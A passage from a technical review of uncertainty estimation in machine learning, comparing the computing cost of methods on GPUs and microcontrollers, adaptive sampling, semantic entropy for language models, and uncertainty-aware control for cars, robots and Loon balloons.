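The counts scale almost exactly with the number of passes and confirm that BatchEnsemble needs as much arithmetic as four separate networks. The extra computation did not improve calibration here, since the plain network had the lowest ECE. On the related Cricket Y recordings, the deep ensemble had the lowest ECE, at 0.038 compared with 0.042, so the ranking on such small datasets is unstable.

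Latency can be higher or lower than an operation count suggests, because it also depends on parallel capacity, memory speed and software. For example, YOLOv8 became five times as fast when the software changed, with the same network running on the same card.

Timing a large batch creates a different problem, because the average time per image understates how long each image waits for an answer. Suppose a GPU takes 20 ms for one image and 256 ms for a batch of 128. The batch averages 2 ms per image, but no image gets an answer in less than 256 ms. If requests arrive at 500 a second, the batch also takes about 256 ms to fill, so the first request waits roughly half a second.

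Ni and colleagues timed complete test runs on photographs of dogs, using batches of 128 on an Nvidia V100 GPU. The plain network, their possibilistic method, the original evidential network and several other one-pass methods each took 52 seconds. Yoon and Kim's mixture version of the evidential network took 61 seconds. PostNet, which estimates how common each input's features were in training, took 96 seconds, and a density-aware evidential network called DAEDL took 264 seconds.

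DAEDL needs only one pass but takes five times as long as an ordinary pass. After training, it fits Gaussians to the network's features, much as DDU does, and evaluating those densities for every new image probably causes the delay. An efficient implementation might be much faster, but an engineer who looked only at the number of passes would expect no delay. The equal times for the other methods are good evidence that changing the training loss adds almost nothing at run time. They do not give the latency for one image, because the 52 seconds is the total for a batched run.

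Some methods that were fast at run time needed a lot of time and memory to train. One pass through the training data took 36 seconds for the plain network, 37 for the possibilistic method and 248 for DUQ, which measures distances between features. DUQ also needed 27 GB of GPU memory instead of 12.

### Stopping when the answer is settled

A system that samples from a posterior usually draws the same number of samples for every input. An easy image may need only a few because every sample gives the same label. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) develops a rule that stops sampling once the leading label is statistically settled.

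After $t$ samples, the system has a lower bound $L_{t,c}$ and an upper bound $U_{t,c}$ on the average probability of each class $c$. The average is over the whole posterior, so it is what the system would get from unlimited samples. If $\hat c$ is the class in the lead, sampling stops when

$$L_{t,\hat c}>\max_{c\neq\hat c}U_{t,c}$$

At that point even the most pessimistic value for the leader beats the most optimistic value for every rival. Denoodt and Hess use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a probability of at least 95%, so the system can check any number of times and stop whenever the condition holds. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would not justify this rule, because each is valid only for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance, and checking repeatedly raises the chance of stopping on a wrong result.

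The first test of the rule used 500 simulated inputs with three classes. About a third were near ties, with averages of 46%, 44% and 10%. The rule found the leading class every time, but about a fifth of the inputs were still unsettled after 400 samples.

The timing test used 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ran on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The samples came from a Laplace approximation over all the weights of an image classifier, so each sample took a full forward pass. Computing the bounds is slow compared with a pass, so the system checked them at only eight points, from 16 samples up to a cap of 200. Agreement in the table means choosing the same label as a separate average of 1,000 samples.

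| Sampling | Mean samples | Mean time per image | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 | 30 | 0.125 s | 98.4% |
| Fixed at 136 | 136 | 0.566 s | 99.8% |
| Fixed at 200 | 200 | 0.813 s | 99.8% |
| Adaptive | 48.6 | 0.253 s | 99.8% |

The smallest fixed budget that matched the adaptive rule's agreement with the reference was 136, and it took 2.2 times as long on average. The adaptive time includes 0.055 seconds for computing the bounds. The rule settled 89.9% of the images, all with labels that agreed with the reference, so the two disagreements were among the 101 images that reached the cap.

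Those 101 images are a problem for a hard deadline because each needed all 200 samples, which take about 0.81 seconds even without the bounds. The slowest tenth of images therefore took longer than the 0.566 seconds of the matching fixed budget. A server with a queue of images benefits from the better average, because it can use the time saved on easy images for the next request. A controller would have to allow for the worst case, in which the adaptive rule is slower than the fixed budget, because time saved on one decision cannot make up for a late one.

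The rule can still be useful with a much lower cap. At about 4 ms per sample, 24 samples take 98 ms, and the answers for about half of the images had settled by then. A system with a limit slightly above 100 ms could act on those answers and take a cautious action on the rest. The designer would need a cautious action that is acceptable to take on about half of all inputs.

Agreement with the reference also does not guarantee accuracy. The classifier was right on 79% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so a system that always agreed with the reference would still mislabel about a fifth of them. The statistical guarantee covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples. A poor approximation to the posterior, or an input unlike the training data, can produce a wrong answer that more samples would not change.

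The extra agreement may not be worth much either. Going from 30 to 136 samples changed the comparison for about 14 images in 1,000. Disagreements mostly occur on near ties. If the two leading classes had calibrated probabilities of 46% and 44%, choosing the better one on all 14 images would add about 0.3 correct labels on average. That is a small gain for 0.44 seconds of computing per image, unless mistaking one class for the other has much worse consequences than the reverse.

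For decisions with unequal consequences, Denoodt and Hess give a second rule, which stops sampling when the bounds show whether any class has an average probability above a threshold $q$. They prove that the rule is valid but did not time it. The braking decision has this form, here with a threshold of 0.001. If the first few samples all put the collision risk near 30%, the lower bound can pass the threshold quickly and the car brakes. But even if every sample gave a risk of exactly zero, it would take about 3,000 samples to show with 95% confidence, without assumptions about the posterior's shape, that the average is below 0.001. At 20 ms each, those samples take a minute to compute, so adaptive sampling cannot confirm in time that the road is safe.

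### Microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a computer on a single chip, used in battery-powered sensors and household devices. It may have too little memory for a second copy of a network. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty methods on two microcontrollers. The smaller, the STM32L432KC, has 64 KB of working memory and up to 256 KB of storage.

Their own method, TCUQ, makes one pass per input and compares the result with those from one, two and four inputs earlier, which it keeps in a small buffer. It combines four signs of trouble into a score:

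- the predicted probabilities have changed sharply
- the network's internal features have changed
- the predicted label keeps switching
- the current prediction has low confidence

The comparison included a deep ensemble and an early-exit ensemble, which adds outputs partway through one network and averages them. Each time is the mean of 1,000 runs.

| Task and chip | Plain network | TCUQ | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble |
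|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands, larger chip | 22.9 ms | 24.0 ms | 34.8 ms | 42.1 ms |
| CIFAR-10 images, larger chip | 58.3 ms | 59.5 ms | 96.0 ms | 84.0 ms |
| Handwritten digits, smaller chip | 5.0 ms | 5.6 ms | 9.5 ms | 23.9 ms |
| Spoken commands, smaller chip | 160 ms | 169 ms | 296 ms | 352 ms |
| CIFAR-10 images, smaller chip | 291 ms | 298 ms | Did not fit | Did not fit |

For CIFAR-10 on the smaller chip, the plain network's program took up 188 KB, which left too little room for either ensemble. TCUQ's program took up 201 KB. Lamaakal and colleagues excluded Monte Carlo dropout from the chip tests because it needs a special software module that they considered impractical on such devices.

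The deep ensemble's times are surprisingly short. Lamaakal and colleagues' default ensemble has five copies of the same network, which should take about five times as long as one copy when run in sequence, but the measured times were only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long. The ensemble on the chips may have had fewer or smaller members, so these figures are a poor basis for predicting how long a five-member ensemble would take.

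The evidence that TCUQ itself adds little computing time is more convincing, because its few extra calculations should run quickly. Lamaakal and colleagues stress that it does the same amount of work for every input, whereas the running time of methods that stop early varies. Constant work makes it easier to schedule other tasks on the chip. Their timing runs blocked interrupts, the signals that switch the processor to other tasks, so TCUQ could still sometimes run slower on a busy device.

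TCUQ's estimates were good for the amount of computation they required, but not the best on every measure. On spoken commands, it gave wrong answers a higher score than right ones 92% of the time, compared with 91% for the deep ensemble and 90% for the plain network. On CIFAR-10, its NLL was 0.427, better than the plain network's 0.523 but worse than the deep ensemble's 0.365. The method relies on consecutive inputs resembling each other, as video frames do. The test streams consisted of separate images and one-second recordings, so its performance on continuous video could be quite different.

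Its rule for declining to answer is also better at detecting a sudden change than a long period of poor performance. The default threshold is the 90% quantile of the scores seen so far, which the chip updates without labels. In steady conditions, about 10% of inputs therefore exceed it, however well or badly the network is doing. When fog arrives, the device at first flags more scenes than usual, but if the fog persists, the threshold rises and the share of flagged scenes falls back towards 10%.

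### Compilers and optical hardware

Larger embedded processors have enough memory for a Bayesian neural network, but repeated sampling is still slow. Klein avoided sampling by using the probabilistic forward pass, which carries means and variances through the network instead. Standard software has no efficient routines for these calculations, so Klein wrote them for TVM, a compiler that turns neural networks into code for a particular processor. Klein then tuned the routines for the ARM processors common in phones and embedded devices.

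The result was several orders of magnitude faster than a naive version of variational inference. Replacing thirty samples with one longer pass can make inference at most thirty times faster, so much of the gain must have come from better code. An ordinary network or an ensemble would also run faster after such tuning, so a fair comparison has to tune them too. When Klein compared approaches within the same compiler, the fastest was an ensemble of last layers on a shared network, trained with a loss term that pushes the members' predictions apart. This agrees with the operation counts for last-layer heads.

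Engineers often compress a network to make it faster, either by removing some of its weights or by storing them with fewer digits. Heidelberg University's *Building AI That Knows When Not to Trust Itself* warns that compression can make an uncertainty method unreliable. The compressed network may choose the same labels as before but assign them different probabilities. An engineer should therefore measure calibration and latency on the same compressed version, because it may be faster than the original but have a worse ECE.

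Analog hardware performs arithmetic with physical quantities such as electric charge or light intensity. It can multiply and add with orders of magnitude less energy than a digital chip, but the results are noisy. For a Bayesian network, this noise can be useful because sampling requires random numbers. Klein worked on an optical prototype that uses the natural fluctuations of chaotic light as its source of randomness. The designer sets how much the light varies, and each run gives a different random sample without a separate random number generator.

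This works only if the noise matches the posterior. Klein's experiments on ordinary networks in analog hardware show why that is difficult. Training with added noise was the best way to make a network tolerate a noisy device, but only when the noise in use resembled the noise in training, and temperature changes can alter a device's noise. Klein developed a training method that varies the noise level to make the network more robust. In an optical Bayesian network, a drift in the noise would also change the reported uncertainty, even if the input and weights stayed the same. The network would need regular checks against known inputs before a controller could rely on it.

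### Language models: when one sample is a whole answer

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question in a single pass by giving each option a probability, so one-pass methods work much as they do for images. Ni and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on a set of science questions. They then tested how well each version's uncertainty distinguished those questions from questions in three other collections. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the plain model scored between 53 and 64. Monte Carlo dropout scored almost the same, and an ensemble improved the scores by less than one point. The possibilistic version scored between 90 and 95, and an improved evidential version between 84 and 94.

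In this test, more passes therefore did not make up for an unsuitable training loss. The possibilistic version also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.113 to 0.031. However, two of the other collections consist of school science questions, many of which the model could probably answer, so a system that declined every question it flagged as unfamiliar might reject many correct answers.

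Open questions require far more computation. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes a forward pass. At 20 ms per pass, an answer of 100 tokens takes 2 seconds. Ten sampled answers take 1,000 passes, or 20 seconds if generated one after another. A server can generate the ten answers in parallel and process the question only once, which brings the wait closer to that for the longest answer, but it still generates ten times as much text. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the reasoning alone adds 40 seconds to each sample.

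The samples are also harder to compare than class probabilities, because the same answer can take many forms. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the share $p_k$ of answers in each group $k$.
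4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Seven of ten answers give 1932 in different words, and three give 1930. The semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. Treating each sentence as a separate outcome would give 3.32 bits, the same as for ten different years. Grouping the answers also takes computation. Checking every pair would add 45 comparisons, but comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes at most 17 in this example.

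Adaptive sampling can reduce the time here too. If no single meaning accounts for more than half of the model's answers, the chance that the first six all agree in meaning is at most about 3%. A system could therefore stop after six matching answers and skip the other four. As with images, this saves time on easy questions, but difficult ones still take the full time.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, not how likely they are to be wrong. If the model has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero. If the user asks for the name of any French city, the entropy is high even though every answer may be correct. To use semantic entropy with a loss function, a designer first has to measure how often the model is wrong at each level of entropy, using questions with known answers.

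A semantic entropy probe avoids the repeated answers at run time. An engineer computes semantic entropy by sampling for a large set of training questions and labels each one as high or low. A simple classifier then learns to predict that label from the model's internal activations:

$$P(\text{high entropy})=s(w^\top h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations from one layer, $s$ is the logistic function, and $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset. With 4,096 activations, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs billions to generate a single token. If the probe reads the activations at the end of the question, the score is ready before the model writes its first word. The system can then answer, ask a person or spend time drawing more samples.

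Like a distilled student network, the probe moves the slow sampling to before deployment and may be unreliable on questions unlike those it was trained on. It also needs the model's activations, which companies usually do not provide to customers who use a model over the internet. Even a probe that matched semantic entropy perfectly would miss mistakes that the model repeats across samples, because semantic entropy misses them too. A test of a probe therefore has to measure how well it detects wrong answers, how closely it matches the sampled entropy, and how much generation time it saves.

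### Measured times by task and hardware

The table lists the main measured times. Rows for different tasks or hardware are not comparable. All the times are averages, and those for dog photographs are averages of complete test runs. None shows the slowest 1% of requests, which an engineer would need for a hard deadline.

| Task | Hardware | Method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in one image | Jetson AGX Orin GPU | Plain network, PyTorch | 20.8 ms | Gomez Fernandez and colleagues |
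| Detecting objects in one image | Jetson AGX Orin GPU | Plain network, TensorRT | 10.6 ms | Gomez Fernandez and colleagues |
| Test run on dog photographs, batches of 128 | V100 GPU | Plain network and most one-pass methods | 52 s per run | Ni and colleagues |
| Test run on dog photographs, batches of 128 | V100 GPU | DAEDL | 264 s per run | Ni and colleagues |
| Classifying one CIFAR-100 image | A100 GPU | Laplace, 30 samples | 125 ms | Denoodt and Hess |
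| Classifying one CIFAR-100 image | A100 GPU | Laplace, 136 samples | 566 ms | Denoodt and Hess |
| Classifying one CIFAR-100 image | A100 GPU | Laplace, adaptive sampling | 253 ms | Denoodt and Hess |
| Recognising one spoken command | STM32L432KC microcontroller | Plain network | 160 ms | Lamaakal and colleagues |
| Recognising one spoken command | STM32L432KC microcontroller | TCUQ | 169 ms | Lamaakal and colleagues |
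| Recognising one spoken command | STM32L432KC microcontroller | Deep ensemble | 296 ms | Lamaakal and colleagues |
| Classifying one CIFAR-10 image | STM32L432KC microcontroller | TCUQ | 298 ms | Lamaakal and colleagues |
| Classifying one CIFAR-10 image | STM32L432KC microcontroller | Deep ensemble | Did not fit in memory | Lamaakal and colleagues |

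## Control experiments: uncertainty inside a feedback loop

The timing experiments measured one prediction at a time. Model predictive control (MPC) needs an uncertainty estimate for every step of the trajectory it plans, and it replans every control period. The controller's commands also affect which states it encounters next, so a poor estimate can lead it into situations that a test set would not contain.

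### From a predicted spread to a safety margin

An MPC controller that accounts for uncertainty carries a mean and a covariance forward along the planned trajectory. The exact distribution of future states usually has no formula, so Bartels, Lahr and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, treat it as Gaussian and linearise the dynamics around the mean:

$$\Sigma_{k+1}=A_k\,\Sigma_k\,A_k^\top+B\,\Sigma_g\,B^\top+\Sigma_w$$

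Here $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the state $k$ steps ahead, and $A_k$ describes how a small change in one state alters the next. $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of a learned correction to the physics model, and $B$ maps that correction onto the parts of the state it affects. $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of random disturbances. The middle term is therefore epistemic and the last is aleatoric.

A constraint such as staying on the track has the form $h(x,u)\le 0$ for state $x$ and command $u$. To satisfy it with probability $p$, the controller requires the mean $\mu_k$ to satisfy it with room to spare:

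$$h(\mu_k,u_k)+\alpha\sqrt{C_k\,\Sigma_k\,C_k^\top}\le 0,\qquad \alpha=\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$C_k$ is the gradient of $h$ with respect to the state, so the square root is the predicted standard deviation of the constraint's value. For 95% probability, the multiplier $\alpha$ is 1.64.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane. Its offset follows $y_{k+1}=a\,y_k+u_k$ plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the variance follows $v_{k+1}=a^2v_k+0.01$. The table gives the margin the car must leave on each side.

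| Steps ahead | Margin if errors persist ($a=1$) | Margin if each step removes 20% of the error ($a=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| 10 | 0.52 m | 0.27 m |
| 25 | 0.82 m | 0.27 m |
| 40 | 1.04 m | 0.27 m |

With $a=1$, each step adds variance that later steps do not remove. Ten steps ahead, the planned path must stay within 48 cm of the centre. From step 37 the margin exceeds 1 m, so no path satisfies the limits on both sides and the optimisation has no solution. The controller then has to shorten its horizon, relax the constraint or choose a more cautious manoeuvre.

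Much of this caution is unnecessary, because the car will measure its position again long before step 37 and correct any error. Scampicchio and colleagues describe a common remedy, in which the plan includes a feedback rule $u=Kx+c$ and the optimiser chooses only $c$. If the rule removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, $a$ falls from 1 to 0.8 and the margin levels off at 27 cm. The feedback uses some of the available steering, so the plan has to keep some in reserve.

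The covariance formula can also make the margin too small. It assumes that the model's errors at different steps are independent, which is reasonable for gusts of wind but not for a wrong estimate of the tyres' grip. If the same unknown error recurs at every step, the standard deviation after ten steps is 1 m instead of 0.32 m. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the independence assumption can severely distort the predicted spread, and they know of no controller with a continually moving horizon that avoids it. Linearisation adds another error. In one of their examples, the true distribution has two peaks and linearisation overestimates its spread, but in other cases it can underestimate the spread.

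The probability $p$ applies to only one constraint at one step. To limit the chance of leaving the lane anywhere in 40 steps to 5%, a designer can divide the risk equally and allow 0.125% per step. The multiplier then rises from 1.64 to 3.02, which almost doubles every margin.

### Fitting the calculation into the control period

If the optimiser treats the covariances as unknowns to solve for, the problem becomes much larger. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, the work for a horizon of $T$ steps grows with

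$$T\,(n_x+n_x^2+n_u)^3$$

where $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $n_u$ the number of commands. Bartels and colleagues control a miniature racing car with nine state variables and three commands. Without the $n_x^2$ covariance entries, the sum in brackets is 12 instead of 93, which makes the count about 465 times smaller. The optimiser also needs derivatives of the Gaussian process's variance, and these take a lot of computing.

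Designers therefore simplify, often by dropping the covariance altogether. Scampicchio and colleagues tabulate roughly thirty applications, of which a dozen propagate no uncertainty along the trajectory and use the Gaussian process only to improve the best guess. Other designers fix the covariance at values calculated from the previous control period's plan. A third approach, zero-order optimisation, calculates the covariances from the current draft of the plan, holds the resulting margins fixed while the solver improves the plan, then recalculates them. If the process converges, the margins match the final plan. However, the solver cannot take into account that a slower or more familiar route would have smaller margins, so the plan satisfies the constraints but may not be the best one.

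*L4acados* (Lahr, Näf and colleagues, 2024) builds this approach into software that connects machine-learning models to a fast MPC solver. The software evaluates the learned model at all steps of the horizon in one batch. It also supports real-time iteration, in which the controller improves the plan only once per control period. The controller prepares the optimisation problem before the next measurement arrives, and afterwards only has to solve it. Lahr and colleagues used the software on a miniature racing car and for a lane change with a full-size vehicle.

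Bartels and colleagues added a Gaussian process that learns while the car is racing. An exact one slows down as data accumulate, so they summarised what it has learned by its values at 80 fixed inducing points. A Kalman filter updates these values after each measurement:

1. Increase the uncertainty at every inducing point, because the car's behaviour may have changed since the last measurement.
2. Compare the car's measured velocities with the prediction.
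3. Use the kernel to work out how much the new error reveals about each inducing point, and adjust the means and covariances.

The filter never has to discard a measurement, because its updates do not slow down as the data grow.

The controller ran at 30 Hz, planned 40 steps (1.3 seconds) ahead, and had a target of 30 ms for all its computation. Solving the optimisation problem took less than 7 ms, so learning and prediction with the Gaussian process took most of the computation time. Bartels and colleagues' plot of the solve times shows that they stayed roughly constant throughout the run with the 80 inducing points. An exact Gaussian process that kept only the latest 400 measurements met the 30 ms target most of the time, while one that kept every measurement became too slow.

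To test the learning, the researchers shifted the car's neutral steering position by up to 0.15 radians (about 9°), starting 15 seconds into each run. Before the shift, all the controllers had similar lap times. Afterwards, the controller without a Gaussian process became slower, weaved along the straights and cut into the safety margin at some corners. The one with the Kalman-filter update kept almost its original pace. The controller using an exact Gaussian process with 400 measurements performed about as well, because recent data contained enough information about the steering.

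This is good evidence for learning online, but not for using the error bars. The learned correction changed both the predicted path and the margins, and the controller's objective depended only on the mean. A comparison with a controller that used the same learned mean but ignored its variance would have separated the two effects. A more accurate best guess can also largely correct the steering fault, as certainty equivalence would suggest.

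### Fast predictions without fast error bars

Two other recent systems made Gaussian processes fast enough for real-time use, but neither used the variance for control. In *Gradient-Enhanced Partitioned Gaussian Processes for Real-Time Quadrotor Dynamics Modeling*, Sang, Rozman and colleagues (2026) modelled the forces, torques and noise of a four-rotor drone. They ran an aerodynamic simulation for 5,000 flight conditions and recorded the derivatives of the outputs with respect to rotor speed and orientation. They gave an ordinary Gaussian process 40,000 simulated points instead, to make up for the missing derivatives.

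Their model divides the flight conditions into ten regions. Before the flight, it calculates and stores most of the matrix arithmetic for each region, including a correction for the influence of data outside that region. During the flight, it looks up the current region and compares the new input only with nearby data. The median prediction time on a desktop computer fell from 372 ms to 18 ms, below the 33 ms limit for running at 30 Hz. A divided model without the derivatives took 35 ms, just over the limit. The fast model was slightly less accurate than an undivided one with the same derivatives.

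We can't tell from a median of 18 ms how often the model would miss the limit. The model is also meant for a flight simulator, which needs one prediction per frame. A controller that planned 40 steps ahead would need at least 40 predictions, which would take about 740 ms if made one after another. Sang and colleagues compared the models by the size of their errors and did not test whether the variances were right. They used the model to simulate a flight under an ordinary controller designed for simpler physics. The drone lost height and overshot its waypoints, so the model is useful for finding weaknesses in a controller before a real flight.

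*Real-time Gaussian Process based Approximate Model Predictive Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Rose, Theiner and Findeisen, 2026) avoids solving an optimisation problem during driving by solving it beforehand for many situations and training Gaussian processes to imitate the resulting commands. On a desktop processor, the Gaussian processes took a median of 0.05 ms, compared with 0.27 ms for a fast model predictive control (MPC) solver. They also drove a small car from a Raspberry Pi with a control period of 1 ms. Their average objective value on the track (lower is better) was 0.0092, against 0.0081 for the MPC controller, and both stayed within 2 cm of the reference path.

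Rose and colleagues used only the mean and left the variance for future work. With their 1,000 stored examples, calculating the variance would take about 1,000 times as many multiplications as the final step of calculating the mean. On a Raspberry Pi, this could use much of a 1 ms control period. The variance would also differ from the spread in an MPC plan because it would measure the system's uncertainty about what the MPC controller would have done, not how likely the car is to leave the track.

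### Driving with two predictors

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better uncertainty estimates improve driving. The researchers gave the same MPC planner different predictions of where other road users would go, and tested it in nuPlan, a benchmark in which the other simulated vehicles react to the planner's car.

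Two of the predictors are neural networks that share most of their design. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion. HAICU also receives class probabilities, for example a 70% chance that an object is a cyclist and a 30% chance that it is a pedestrian. Both output a mixture of normal distributions for each future position. The third predictor projects each road user forward at a constant velocity and assigns the same small uncertainty to every predicted position.

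For each component of the mixture, the planner draws an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It then enlarges the ellipse to account for the size of both vehicles and keeps the centre of its own vehicle outside. At 95% probability, a circular distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m gives a radius of 2.4 m before the vehicles' size is added. Wider predictions leave less of the road available.

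The table shows the results for a horizon of 8 seconds. The position error is for the best of five sampled paths, and progress is relative to that of an expert driver. The standard deviations follow from the reported entropies if the distributions have the same spread in every direction.

| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
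| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| NLL | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Typical standard deviation | 2.4 m | 0.95 m | 0.14 m |
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that passing on class uncertainty helps a planner in complex traffic, and that NLL and entropy matter more for planning than position error. HAICU led to the best driving despite having the largest position error. The gap of 0.24 between the two networks is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

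The explanation is much less certain. nuPlan contains no class probabilities, so HAICU had no class uncertainty to use in these drives. Both networks had trained on another dataset that does include them, and HAICU may have learned to predict better from that data, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from other differences between the two trained networks. Better calibration is not the obvious reason either, because the two had the same calibration error at 8 seconds. At 3 seconds HAICU's error was slightly worse, at 0.19 compared with 0.17, yet it still had the higher driving score. Shah and colleagues call HAICU better calibrated based on its NLL, which also rewards sharpness.

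NLL does not predict the driving scores well either. The constant-velocity predictor had an NLL of 1,720, so other vehicles often ended up far outside its narrow distributions, yet it led to better driving than Trajectron++, whose NLL was 3.29. The same reversal occurred at the 3-second horizon. HAICU's lead over constant velocity was only 0.07, or about 1.2 standard errors if the results are independent, so these runs do not clearly show that a learned distribution is better than a simple guess with a fixed margin. Many nuPlan scenarios have nearly constant speeds, which favours the simple predictor.

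Another possible explanation is that Trajectron++'s wide predictions left the planner too little room. Its ellipses had about 6.5 times the area of HAICU's, and the car made much less progress. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of width by multiplying every predicted covariance by a constant before planning. Reducing Trajectron++'s covariance to a quarter halved the standard deviation to about 1.2 m, close to HAICU's, but raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.58. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as where the network predicts vehicles will go. In one example, Trajectron++ missed a nearby vehicle's right turn that HAICU predicted.

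For HAICU, shrinking the covariance to a third raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77, and enlarging it fivefold lowered the score to 0.64. Shah and colleagues infer that HAICU's original distributions were too wide, but the improvement is within the margin of error, and the unscaled score of 0.73 in this test was lower than the 0.79 in the main comparison. Shrinking the covariance also raised progress from 0.60 to 0.68 but reduced the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds, so a designer who put more weight on safety might prefer the wider distributions.

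Shah and colleagues' exact collision constraint makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so a solver can take an unpredictable time or stop at a poor solution. They report that the problem was solvable in practice but give no solve times, so the experiment does not show that a car could solve it before its next command was due.

### Calibrated predictions in a crowd

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, changed the calibration of a predictor while keeping its architecture the same. They took four networks that predict pedestrians' paths and trained each one twice, once with its usual NLL loss and once with a new loss. The new loss uses the squared distance between a pedestrian's actual position $x$ and the predicted mean, measured relative to the predicted spread:

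$$d^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

If the predicted normal distribution is right, the chance that $d^2$ is at most $c$ is $1-e^{-c/2}$. The ellipses at one, two and three standard deviations should therefore contain 39%, 86% and 99% of actual positions. The loss penalises differences between these percentages and those observed in training. A separate term penalises errors in the mean, because a predictor with large errors could otherwise match the percentages by predicting equally large ellipses.

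They trained and tested the networks on four collections of recorded pedestrian paths, which gave 16 pairs of predictors. An MPC planner then steered a simulated robot through the recorded crowds, in 44 to 108 scenarios per collection. The robot succeeded if it reached its goal without hitting anyone or getting stuck. The new loss raised the success rate in ten pairs and lowered it in five, with one tie. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues note that large improvements in calibration helped the planner while modest ones did not. Their results divide quite cleanly along those lines:

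| Change in average calibration error | Pairs | Success rate rose | No change | Success rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.035 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fell by less, or rose | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The dividing line of 0.035 was chosen after looking at the results, so the pattern needs confirmation on new data. The drops in success rate were also small, between one and three scenarios each. Three of the five drops came from a collection where the robot already succeeded at least 91% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The largest gains were bigger than these drops. On one collection of 52 scenarios, better calibration raised a network's success rate from 71% to 85%, or about seven more successful runs.

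The smallest collection gives the clearest evidence that a good spread is valuable even when the mean predictions get worse. There, the new loss increased the network's average position error from 1.14 m to 3.25 m but reduced its calibration error from 0.157 to 0.060. The success rate rose from 80% to 91%, although the robot took about twice as long to reach its goal and followed a path 30% longer.

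Those detours suggest that the robot may have benefited from extra caution rather than from calibration itself. The path became longer in 15 of the 16 pairs. The planner penalizes approaching a pedestrian in proportion to the predicted standard deviation divided by the distance. Doubling the standard deviation therefore doubles the penalty at any given distance, whether or not the wider prediction is accurate. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could widen the original predictions by a constant and see whether the robot does just as well. The study checks the calibration of a predictor with ellipses that are too wide, but doesn't test it with the planner.

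The planner's limit on collision probability probably contributed less. The planner approximates this probability by multiplying the predicted density of the pedestrian's position, evaluated at the robot's position, by the area in which the two would touch. Spreading the prediction out lowers its peak density, so beyond a certain point more uncertainty lowers the estimated probability. With the reported settings and a round distribution, the limit never requires the robot to stay more than 0.54 m from a pedestrian's predicted position, and it has no effect once the standard deviation exceeds 0.63 m. A separate rule already keeps the robot 0.8 m away, so for round distributions the uncertainty affects the robot only through the planner's cost function. The limit can still matter for long, narrow distributions.

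Together, the nuPlan and crowd experiments support a narrower claim than either group makes: the shape and size of a predictive distribution can change how well a planner performs, even when the average prediction gets no better. A single calibration score does not reliably indicate which predictor will lead to better driving, because driving also depends on where the predictor places probability and how the planner turns it into a cost or a margin. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also report no solve times, so neither experiment tests whether the planner can meet a real-time deadline.

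### A balloon that chose its winds

An earlier flight trial put uncertainty estimates into a working control system with a much longer control period. Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could steer only by rising or sinking into a layer of air moving in a more useful direction, and forecasts of those winds were often wrong.

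*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) combined wind forecasts with the balloon's own measurements in a Gaussian process, which gave a wind estimate and an uncertainty for each altitude. The uncertainty grew with distance from the places the balloon had measured. A neural network took the estimates and uncertainties as inputs and chose whether the balloon should rise, sink or stay at its altitude. The network learned in simulation, using the quantile form of distributional reinforcement learning.

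With this design, the balloon's network could learn from many simulated flights when an uncertain but promising wind was worth trying, whereas an MPC designer sets a multiplier such as 1.64 and calculates a margin from it. The balloon also measures the wind at each new altitude it moves to, so its actions reduce uncertainty about the wind. This is one of the conditions under which certainty equivalence fails.

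In a 39-day trial over the Pacific Ocean, the new controller kept balloons within 50 km of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's earlier controller, an extra 1.7 hours a day. The trial is stronger evidence of practical benefit than a simulation because it tested the controller in real winds, which may not match the designers' assumptions. But it compared two complete controllers, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty inputs, the distributional training or reinforcement learning in general.

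Computing time was not a serious obstacle because the balloon made a decision only every three minutes, 5,400 times the control period of the miniature racing car.

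## Deployed systems: live tests, operating records and an accident

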